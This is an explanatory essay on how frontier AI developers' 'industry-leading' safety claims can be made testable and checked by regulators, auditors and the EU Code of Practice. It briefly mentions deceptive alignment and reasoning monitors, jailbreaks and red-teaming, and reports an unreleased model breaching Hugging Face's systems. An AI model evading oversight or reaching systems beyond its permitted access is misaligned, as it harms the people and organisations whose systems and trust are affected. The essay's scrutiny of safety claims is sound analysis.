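# Industry-leading safety claims by AI developers and how regulators check them

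## What developers claim and why outsiders find it hard to check

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta (Muse Spark). The abilities that make these models useful to a laboratory or a software team could also help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore use safeguards, which are measures that make such harm less likely or less severe. These include filters on what the model will answer, limits on who may use it, monitoring, and security for the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the model).

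Developers also tell customers, investors and governments that their safeguards lead the industry. These claims are hard to check because there is no agreed standard for comparing safeguards across companies, and each company keeps most of its evidence private.

### What the companies have written

OpenAI has made the broadest claim. On 21 May 2024, in a list of safety practices for the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies, OpenAI (2024) called its models "industry-leading on both capabilities and safety". On 7 February 2025, in an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) credited the security architecture of its research supercomputers with helping it deliver "industry-leading models in both capabilities and safety".

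In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework*, a post of 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind announced an "industry leading approach to deceptive alignment risk", the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. The approach was to watch for the point at which models can reason well enough to do this, and to explore automated monitoring of that reasoning. The company added that it did not expect such monitoring to suffice for stronger models.

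Meta wrote in its safety report on Muse Spark that the model shows "state-of-the-art refusal across a range of benchmarks" (fixed sets of test questions) on hazardous work in chemistry and biology. Fortune (2026) covered the model's launch on 8 April 2026.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic writes that "we broadly expect to lead the industry" in practices that reduce the risks from AI. This forecast is part of the company's plans for AI systems that can automate or dramatically speed up research, and the sentence ends with a disclaimer that Anthropic cannot guarantee the safety level of AI that advanced.

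In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of "world-class internal red-teaming". Red-teaming is the practice of attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. To count as world-class, its internal method had to find jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a safeguard, at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding them. The comparison is demanding and probably useful, but Anthropic assembled the bug bounty group and scored the results itself, and no other developer's red team took part.

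The older statements offer even less to compare. OpenAI's May 2024 page lists ten practices, some in detail (more than 70 outside experts helped assess the risks of GPT-4o), but it does not compare any of them with what another company did. Google DeepMind's post likewise does not describe how any rival handled deceptive alignment.

### The documents that carry the claims

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies severe risks and what it will do about them. Examples include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). Officials are among the main readers, since companies now write these policies with the law in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, draws on frontier safety laws, international risk-management standards and unspecified "industry best practices". A framework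 mostly records what a developer intends to do, and those intentions change. Google DeepMind has issued four versions since May 2024. Anthropic issued five between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the first of those dropped a promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anyone checking a claim from a framework therefore has to note which version it came from.

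Developers release a system card with a new model, which reports their tests of the model and the safeguards around it. Customers use the card when deciding whether to build on the model, and outside researchers use it in their own work. Google's versions are short model cards and longer safety reports. Meta calls its version a Safety & Preparedness Report, and promised in April 2026 that these reports would include "where our evaluations fell short". Developers also decide when to publish. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was missing, in apparent breach of promises Google had made to governments.

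Risk reports are newer. A system card covers one model, whereas a risk report assesses the overall risk from a developer's models after safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, covering every model it has released and some it uses only internally. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's case about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their makers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. The numbering lets a critic dispute one claim without having to dispute the whole case. The policy requires a comparison with competitors' safeguards only when Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

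Marketing is the most loosely worded of these forms. Launch posts and policy pages reach far more people than long technical reports, and usually repeat the adjectives without the caveats. Investors rely on securities filings, which need to be read carefully alongside a developer's other documents. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended share prospectus with a system card published a day earlier and found that they addressed different questions about the same safety threshold.

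### One filter, and the terms for judging it

For example, a developer may use a filter to block questions about making biological weapons. A separate model, called a classifier, scores the user's question, then scores the answer piece by piece as the chatbot produces it. The system stops the answer if the score gets too high. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for this kind of filter, which is still on its policy's history page (Anthropic, 2026). The plan has three other layers: controls on who gets access, slower monitoring that examines answers more thoroughly afterwards, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks.

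Residual risk is the risk that remains while a safeguard, here the filter, is running. Some dangerous questions get through, some trusted users have exemptions, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. A simple error rate is a poor guide to residual risk because it doesn't show which questions the filter misses. A filter that misses one question in a thousand leaves little risk if the misses are schoolroom chemistry, but a lot if they are the few steps on which a weapons builder would otherwise get stuck. Developers use residual risk in their own decisions. In a report written by its own teams and dated 9 July 2026, Meta (2026) rated its Muse Spark 1.1 model "high risk" before safeguards, judged that safeguards had cut the residual risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model on that basis.

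Marginal risk, by contrast, is the risk that one developer adds to what other developers' models already pose. If a rival's chatbot answers the same weapons question freely, a leak in this filter adds little marginal risk, but the residual risk is unchanged. A company can therefore report a small marginal risk even when the industry as a whole is dangerous. In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risk in absolute terms even where its own contribution is limited.

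In an external evaluation, people from outside the company test the model or its safeguards. They might spend two weeks trying to get a weapons recipe past the filter and then report how often they succeeded. An external auditor checks the company's claims, using non-public material such as logs of what the filter missed, the list of exempt users and records of which products the filter covered. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the company told the truth and met the relevant standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of auditing. A filter could do well in a two-week evaluation even though the company's claim about it was false, if the company had switched it on for only one of its products.

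### Who can see what

Even inside a developer, few people see everything. Anthropic promises in its policy to give the full risk report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Until July 2026, it promised all of those staff the full report. It changed this because some of the information was both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive. The public gets a version with more removed. The raw material for all three versions is test scores for unreleased models, usage logs, security controls, and reports from staff that the company has broken its own policy. Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on those staff reports. If the company confirms one that involves a material safety risk, it "may" tell the public.

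Customers see the model's answers and whatever the company publishes. They can ask a forbidden question and see the filter block it, but they cannot see what it let through for other people last month or what the security team found when it tested the building. Published test results do not solve this problem because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, they rarely give the precise test conditions or show whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

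Regulators start from the same public documents as other outsiders, plus whatever developers volunteer or the law requires them to disclose. Outsiders sometimes cannot find out whether a government body has tested a model. When Fortune asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, Google's spokesperson did not say whether the company had submitted it to the British or American government institute, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

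Outside analysts see the same dependence on developers' own accounts at more than one company. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, welcomed Anthropic's new reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still largely rely on self-reporting. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged Google DeepMind's latest update an improvement but still found "limited external accountability".

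Developers are hardly better placed than customers to check a rival's safeguards. A developer can know its own safeguards in depth, but to say that they are the best, it must also know everyone else's, and for those it has much the same high-level descriptions as the public. Anthropic, which expects to lead the industry, comes close to conceding this in an appendix on commitments tied to competitors' conduct, where it writes that in many cases "we will not have enough information" to tell whether the relevant situation has arisen. Nothing in the statements above from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta suggests that they know more about their competitors.

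### Reasons to overstate and reasons to keep quiet

A reputation for safety is worth money to an AI developer, partly because it helps with hiring. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits join the company because they have heard of some responsible practice there. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down, and says those employers take much more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He argues that this competition raises standards across the industry, and it may well do so. But it rewards practices that people have heard about, and recruits, like other outsiders, cannot see the company's logs. A company that overstates a mediocre safeguard therefore gets the same benefit until somebody checks.

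Developers also direct safety claims at governments. OpenAI addressed both of its "industry-leading" statements to international summits. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged developers to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), so they benefit when officials trust them to do it. Their safety claims may not all be attempts to hold off regulation, since Amodei's essay calls for legislation on risk assessment and auditing, and OpenAI supports a comprehensive federal framework, though one that would override state laws on the same risks.

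However, employees who have read the full risk report can object if the public version misleads, and Anthropic's policy depends on their doing so. Developers also volunteer unflattering facts. OpenAI called itself industry-leading and wrote on the same page that it would need stronger security to withstand sophisticated attacks by states.

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's policy lists the main ones for redacting a risk report: legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. The safety reason applies to details that would weaken safeguards if published. Anthropic's 2024 security plan, for example, included decoys such as fake model weights to catch intruders. Disclosing that decoys exist harms no one, but publishing a list of them would make them useless. The exact rules of a weapons filter are also sensitive, since an attacker could use them to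 work out how to word a question.

Developers may also withhold information for both commercial and safety reasons, which outsiders cannot then separate. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a Berkeley non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, access to internal data on how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that heavy redaction made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and because they could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but a reader cannot tell which of them explains a given redaction, or whether the missing passage would have embarrassed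 the company. METR had negotiated a partial remedy. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

### Who might check

Regulators can enforce AI safety laws and rules requiring truthful business statements, and in some cases can demand documents. Government testing institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI says it was among the first companies to sign with both. Non-profit evaluators such as METR test models and review developers' reasoning, on terms they negotiate with each company. Commercial auditors could check safety claims as accountants check financial statements, but this kind of auditing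 is new. Anthropic's policy describes outside review of its risk reports as an experiment, with "no well-established organizations or procedures" to draw on. Courts usually get involved last, after harm or a complaint. They can order a company to produce its records and decide whether what it told people was false.

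## Turning "industry-leading" into a claim that can be tested

A regulator, auditor or court can check one of these claims only after somebody has worked out what would make it false. OpenAI's phrase "industry-leading on both capabilities and safety" doesn't make that clear. If a critic showed that a competitor guarded its model weights better than OpenAI did, OpenAI could reply that it had meant its filters.

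### Five details to settle first

A claim becomes testable once it specifies an attribute, a set of competitors, a date, a measure and the evidence.

The attribute is what the company says it does better. "Safety" is too broad because it covers filters against weapons questions, security for the model weights, and oversight of the models staff use internally, among other things. A company can be strong on one of these and weak on another. The choice of competitors matters almost as much. Beating every frontier developer is harder than beating three, and a company can sometimes rank first by leaving out whoever is ahead.

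The date of a claim matters because its meaning can change while its wording stays the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) includes a sentence saying that the company expects to "lead the industry", and version 3.4, from July, repeats it word for word. But Anthropic had redefined the threshold for automated AI research that the sentence is attached to. In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. By July, it was either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly came from automation.

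A testable claim needs a measure, which is the number or rule that decides who is ahead, and evidence that a sceptic could inspect. When Anthropic compared its internal red-teaming with its bug bounties, it gave the dates of the bounties (20 April to 11 September 2026) but used a fairly soft measure, whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Someone with access to both sets of jailbreaks could still show that the result was wrong, which nobody could do with the bare phrase "world-class".

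A testable claim about a weapons filter might read: "On 1 October 2026 our filter stopped a larger share of 2,000 attempts to get help with biological weapons than the filters of these four named competitors, in a test that an outside laboratory ran on all five." A checker could ask the laboratory for its results and rerun some of the attempts. This claim is much more modest than "industry-leading", which is probably one reason companies seldom write this way.

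### Four things the phrase can mean

Even with an attribute fixed, "leading" has at least four readings, and different facts would refute each.

A company may mean that its written safety policy is the best in the industry. A checker can refute this by finding a competitor's policy that was in force on the same date and made stronger commitments. Anyone can look for one online. But policies are often hard to compare. One developer may promise to act at an earlier warning sign while another promises stronger action later, so neither policy is plainly better. This reading of the claim also leaves out whether the company follows its policy.

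A company that calls its safeguards "industry-leading" may mean that they have the lowest failure rate. For a filter, that is the share of harmful attempts that get through. A competitor's lower rate would refute the claim if the tester ran the same attempts against both filters under the same conditions. Scores from each company's own test can't settle it, because one test may be easier than the other.

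A claim to have the lowest residual risk is much broader, because it covers every safeguard and depends heavily on what the model can do. A weak model with no filter may leave less residual risk than a powerful model behind the best filter in the industry. A company can therefore have the lowest failure rate without having the lowest residual risk. To refute a claim of lowest residual risk, a checker would need to estimate, for at least two companies, how many people tried to cause harm, what they obtained, how much it helped them and how likely a theft was. Most of that information is internal to the companies.

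Finally, the phrase may state an aspiration, as Anthropic's does. Because "we expect to lead" describes what the company believed, internal plans showing that it expected to fall behind would refute the statement, but a competitor's current lead would not. The dated goals in Anthropic's roadmap are easier to check than the sentence in its policy, because they can also be compared with what the company has achieved by the deadline.

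Meta's "state-of-the-art refusal across a range of benchmarks" is a claim about failure rates. OpenAI's phrase could have any of the four meanings. It makes sense to ask a company which meaning it intends before testing the claim, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that fits the results.

### How three developers can all come first

Suppose a checker overcomes these difficulties and scores three developers on three attributes, each out of ten. The scores and weights below are invented.

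| Developer | Misuse safeguards | Security | Internal oversight | Equal weights | Weights 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | Weights 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6 | 6.67 | **7.6** | 6.0 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.00 | 6.6 | **7.8** |
| C | 7 | 7 | 8 | **7.33** | 7.2 | 7.2 |

With equal weights, C comes first. A comes first if misuse safeguards count for 0.6 of the total (0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6), and B does if security counts for 0.6. All three can therefore advertise that they lead the industry without misstating a score.

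This can happen without extreme weights. If the other two attributes share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes C once misuse safeguards count for more than 50% of the total, and B overtakes C once security counts for more than about 43%, not far above the 33% it gets under equal weights. Reasonable people could easily differ by that much, so a ranking means little unless its author publishes the weights, preferably before seeing the scores.

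Averages also let A's excellent filter make up for its poor security, even though a thief who runs stolen model weights on his own computers bypasses the filter. If an attacker can choose the easiest way in, the lowest score is more informative than the average. C has the highest minimum, at 7, compared with 6 for B and 5 for A. But ranking by the lowest score isn't the only sensible rule either. A developer can claim to lead under every weighting of the attributes only if it scores at least as well as every other developer on each one, and no developer in the table does.

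### Failure rates and failure totals

Two companies can also each lead on the same attribute, depending on whether it is measured as a rate or a total. For example, one company's filter might fail on 0.5% of harmful attempts and a smaller company's on 1%. If the first company runs a very popular chatbot and receives 10 million harmful attempts a year, its filter lets through 50,000. If the smaller company receives 1 million, its filter lets through 10,000, a fifth as many.

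Neither figure measures how dangerous the answers were. A business choosing a filter for its own product should look at the failure rate, because it will bring its own users. A government worried about how much dangerous help reaches the public should look at the total. To get its total down to 10,000, the popular chatbot would need a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of its competitor's. The public is exposed to the answers that get through, and a company with ten times the harmful traffic probably has more money to spend on stopping it. Those are reasons to set the stricter target, even though the chatbot's owner might call it an unfair penalty for success.

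### Coming first and still being unsafe

Suppose a government decides the public can tolerate 1,000 of these dangerous answers a year. Both companies exceed the limit, one by a factor of fifty and the other by a factor of ten, although each can say that it leads on something. A company can therefore rank first among its competitors in relative safety and still fail on absolute safety, which depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

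The AI company with the best safety practices in the industry may still fall short of what is needed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. The grades are reviewers' judgments, and other reviewers might be more generous. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, made the same point about Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

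Developers sometimes answer questions about absolute risk by pointing to their marginal risk. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. In the example, the two companies together let through 60,000 dangerous answers a year. If the popular chatbot shut down and all its attackers moved to the smaller one, which has a weaker filter, the total would rise to 110,000. The popular chatbot's developer could then truthfully say that its presence makes the world safer. But if none of the attackers moved, the total would fall to 10,000. Shutting down would raise the total only if more than half of the attackers moved. A marginal-risk argument therefore needs evidence about what attackers would do instead, which a company's own failure rate doesn't provide.

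The marginal-risk argument can also mislead when several companies use it at once. If three chatbots all answer the same weapons question, removing any one of them changes nothing, because the attacker can ask the other two. Each company can correctly report a marginal risk of zero, even though the three together have helped the attacker. A checker should therefore ask for the absolute risk as well. European rules use a related comparison, with a "similarly safe or safer" model.

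### What Anthropic promises to do about competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its absolute promise to "keep risks below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The 2026 versions instead contain three promises that depend on competitors, listed in Appendix A, and some modest ones that hold whatever competitors do, such as keeping its weapons filters at least as strong as they are now.

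| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence needed | Who decides | Does delay follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor soon will | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Anthropic | Yes, as needed to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
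| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or soon will have, a highly capable model can make such an argument | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Anthropic, on its "best efforts" to assess them | Yes, until Anthropic matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| General upleveling | One competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about that competitor | Anthropic | Not necessarily; Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to catch up |

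A model is "highly capable" here if it has passed the threshold for automated AI research described above, which GovAI calls a very high bar. Until a model passes that threshold, general upleveling is the only one of the three promises that applies, and it is the only one without a promised delay. GovAI still considers general upleveling a valuable addition and would like other companies to copy it, because it gives each developer a reason to adopt a competitor's improvements.

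The promise about competitors with strong measures applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all the competitors at that level. A single careless or secretive company is therefore enough to stop it from applying, and Anthropic then has no duty under Appendix A to match the careful ones.

Anthropic alone decides whether a scenario applies. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, settles questions about how to interpret it and makes the final decision on deployment plans jointly with the chief executive. The company's board approves changes to the policy.

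Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that none of the listed scenarios covers a strong competitor that is level with Anthropic or close behind and has worse safeguards. He thinks this is the most likely situation, and he presumes that Anthropic would go ahead as long as it felt its own safeguards were sufficiently better. Anthropic has since clarified, in version 3.1, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. In version 3.4 it goes slightly further and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out. A checker can't test either statement, because Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it and still keep its word.

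The most useful document for checking a comparative claim would be the "competitive landscape analysis" that Anthropic promises in its policy. It would cover what Anthropic knows about how its current and future models, and its safeguards, compare with those of relevant competitors. It would also explain how the comparison affected Anthropic's decision, what benefits the company expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But Anthropic owes the analysis only when it relies partly on marginal risk in a high-risk industry. Otherwise, a customer who wanted to test whether the company leads would have no right to the comparison. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the board, must also approve the risk report. Anthropic itself judges whether it has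 relied on marginal risk "partly" or given it "a major role".

### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta treat competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from an absolute rule that the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model at the higher "Critical" level, the company must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards are needed.

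In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception that says it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception at the time.

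The duty to admit the change publicly is the best part of this clause, because it gives outsiders a date and an event to examine. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a competitor has released a dangerous model without safeguards, a second one may well add little risk, for the same reason that three chatbots can each have a marginal risk of zero.

The clause may not last. In May OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But in August the company said it was rewriting the document after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI was still using the existing framework, under which its *Path to Astra* classified the Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity.

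Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* states that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that the company's own adoption would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google DeepMind (2025) had already made the same argument about security in February 2025, calling it a collective-action problem. Neither passage specifies when safeguards should be raised or lowered, or who decides. The passages could support relaxing a safeguard that competitors have not adopted, but they could equally support common rules, and Google DeepMind used the 2025 passage to call for common industry standards.

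Meta's position is the hardest to determine. Its Frontier AI Framework is one of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It adds that "some" of them cite competitors, but does not say there whether Meta is one of those. Meta based its release of Muse Spark 1.1 on an absolute judgment of residual risk, so in that case at least, it did not need to justify the release by what other developers were doing.

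OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's earlier one. According to GovAI, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was racing recklessly towards global catastrophe. The next version widened this to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. Both versions set a high standard that Anthropic could lower in response to competitors' behaviour. Since February 2026, Anthropic has started from a lower standard that can rise because of competitors' behaviour or a clear lead. On paper, OpenAI now starts from the higher standard, but the practical effect depends on how readily it would use the exception.

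### Would a lone pause help?

Anthropic defends relative promises by arguing that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI's researchers agree that the collective-action problem is real. They disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They warmed to it after comparing the alternatives, preferring a company that openly drops a promise to one that keeps a promise it won't follow. Anthropic could have kept the old promise, paused, and fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used its exception, which would have given the company a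 reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, is more enthusiastic. He thinks the old policy set some targets that no company could reach in time. One was security strong enough to protect the weights from state-backed thieves, which he thought might have required a pause of years. Such targets also gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. He thinks risk reports are more likely to be honest if they cannot block a release, and Mowshowitz agrees on this point. But Karnofsky sees Appendix A mainly as a signal of intentions, and says it is very hard for Anthropic to know the state of its competitors' safeguards.

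That admission weakens the case for relative promises more than he acknowledges. In the chatbot example, withdrawing made things worse only if more than half of the attackers moved to the weaker filter. The argument against a lone pause likewise depends on how close the competitors are and how much worse their safeguards would be, which Anthropic says it often won't know.

### Can everyone's standards sink together?

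If each developer promises only to keep up with the others, none has to strengthen its safeguards first. Standards can also fall without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose a careless developer releases a dangerous model, and OpenAI uses its exception to relax its safeguards while staying a little more protective than that developer. Anthropic's duty to match the strong measures of its top-level competitors then lapses, because one or two of them lack such measures. The careless developer can then point out that the leaders have relaxed their safeguards too. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might eventually stop this decline, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met.

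There is some evidence that pledges have already weakened, but none that one company's retreat caused another's. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described the weakened pause pledges as a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the board. GovAI worries that other companies will treat Anthropic's rewrite as permission to weaken their own commitments without copying its risk reports and roadmap. It also notes that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and cut only its promises about future ones, which means the policies have so far weakened more on paper than in practice.

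When it is in the lead, Anthropic promises a "strong argument" that it has contained the risk. Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is strong. He writes that readers who trust Anthropic to do this should ask whether they would also trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. He accepts that a government with a veto over releases could abuse it. Until there is a process that people can trust, he wants concrete requirements instead. He also worries that a company with no duty to pause will stop maintaining the practical ability to do so.

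Anthropic's own policy is close to its critics' view on who should judge safety claims. It says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. GovAI replied that a company that believes this should push harder for regulation, and called the present arrangement "grading its own homework". Outside review of a risk report is required only in narrow circumstances.

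Amodei argues that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them, because recruits and customers can reward good practice. Mowshowitz doubts that this is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the first race does not make up for the second if even the best available practices are badly inadequate. His objection is about how safe those practices are in absolute terms, so even solid proof that Anthropic leads on every attribute would not answer it.

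Anthropic has since slowed down slightly on its own. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported in November 2026 that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on its safeguards. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on later models. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. A leading developer can evidently accept a delay of a few weeks, but this is little evidence about the pause of years that Karnofsky feared. Anthropic also said it would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security by January did not satisfy it. That condition is absolute because it depends on Anthropic's own progress, whatever its competitors do, but Anthropic will again decide whether that progress is sufficient.

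## Choosing the standard to measure against

When Anthropic decides in January whether its progress on safety is good enough, it will apply its own standard. A checker needs a standard that the company can't adjust to suit the result. The three main kinds are fixed requirements, the state of the art and management-system standards.

A fixed requirement sets out in advance what a company must do or achieve. For example, a regulator might require a weapons filter to stop 99% of a published set of attempts. A filter that stops 99.1% and one that stops 99.99% would both pass, although the first lets through ninety times as many attempts. Passing therefore doesn't show which developer is ahead, but a developer that fails a test its competitor passes can hardly claim to lead on that attribute.

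The state of the art is the best practice currently available, so it changes over time. A filter that meets it in January can fall short in June because somebody has found a better method. Of the possible standards, this one is closest to a comparative claim, since a checker has to know the best methods before judging any developer. But several developers can meet it at once, so a pass shows only that a company isn't behind.

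A management-system standard covers how a company organises its work, such as who is responsible for the filter, how often staff test it and what they do when they find a weakness. A pass shows that the company has a routine for finding and fixing weaknesses, but the filter may still be poor.

### How the EU Code uses "state of the art"

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains all three kinds. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter as independent experts appointed by the European Commission, which published the Code on 10 July 2025. The chapter covers "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Developers must always consider four of them: weapons of mass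 destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as "a minimum standard of practice", so meeting it does not show that a company leads the industry.

The chapter's glossary ranks practices in three levels. The lowest is "best practice", which is whatever the providers of these advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at a given time. Next is "state of the art", defined as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "More innovative" methods rank above that. A measure at any level is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose. But an introductory passage adds that appropriate measures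 will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

The chapter requires the state of the art mostly for measurement. This requirement covers a developer's safety framework, its tests of the model, its modelling and estimates of risk, its techniques for checking whether safeguards work, and elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do so that a test doesn't underestimate it. The safeguards themselves only have to be "appropriate", including "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

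A developer can therefore comply with the Code while using a filter that isn't the best available, as long as the developer has measured the remaining risk with the best available tools and found it acceptable. This is a reasonable way to regulate, but it makes compliance weak evidence that a developer's safeguards are industry-leading.

Other parts of the chapter are fixed requirements. Developers must encrypt stored model weights with at least 256-bit security where appropriate, and check at least every six months who has access to them. Their security must take account of attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Developers must also give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

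Commitment 8, the management-system part, covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist for it. A company has to assign responsibility for overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate.

The most useful evidence for an assessor may be a record that developers must keep for the AI Office. A developer that relies on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method must be able to justify the choice on request. That justification would show what the company considered state of the art on a given date, and an assessor could compare it with what other companies and researchers were doing at the time.

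### A comparative safety claim with written criteria

The Code lets a developer skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this claim separately for each systemic risk, and each claim has to meet two sets of conditions.

A reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. Second, the developer must have "sufficient visibility" into how the model works, what it can do and what safeguards it has. The Code assumes this visibility for the developer's own models, but for other models only if the developer has all the information it would need to assess them fully, including the weights. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the reference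 model's risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference model. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. The models must also have no known differences, in their safeguards or anything else, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to account for missing information and uncertain measurements.

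*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the idea with three Claude models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Suppose Anthropic trains all three at once and shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe. If it applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can use Opus as the reference instead of repeating all the work.

The claim settles the five details that "industry-leading" leaves open:

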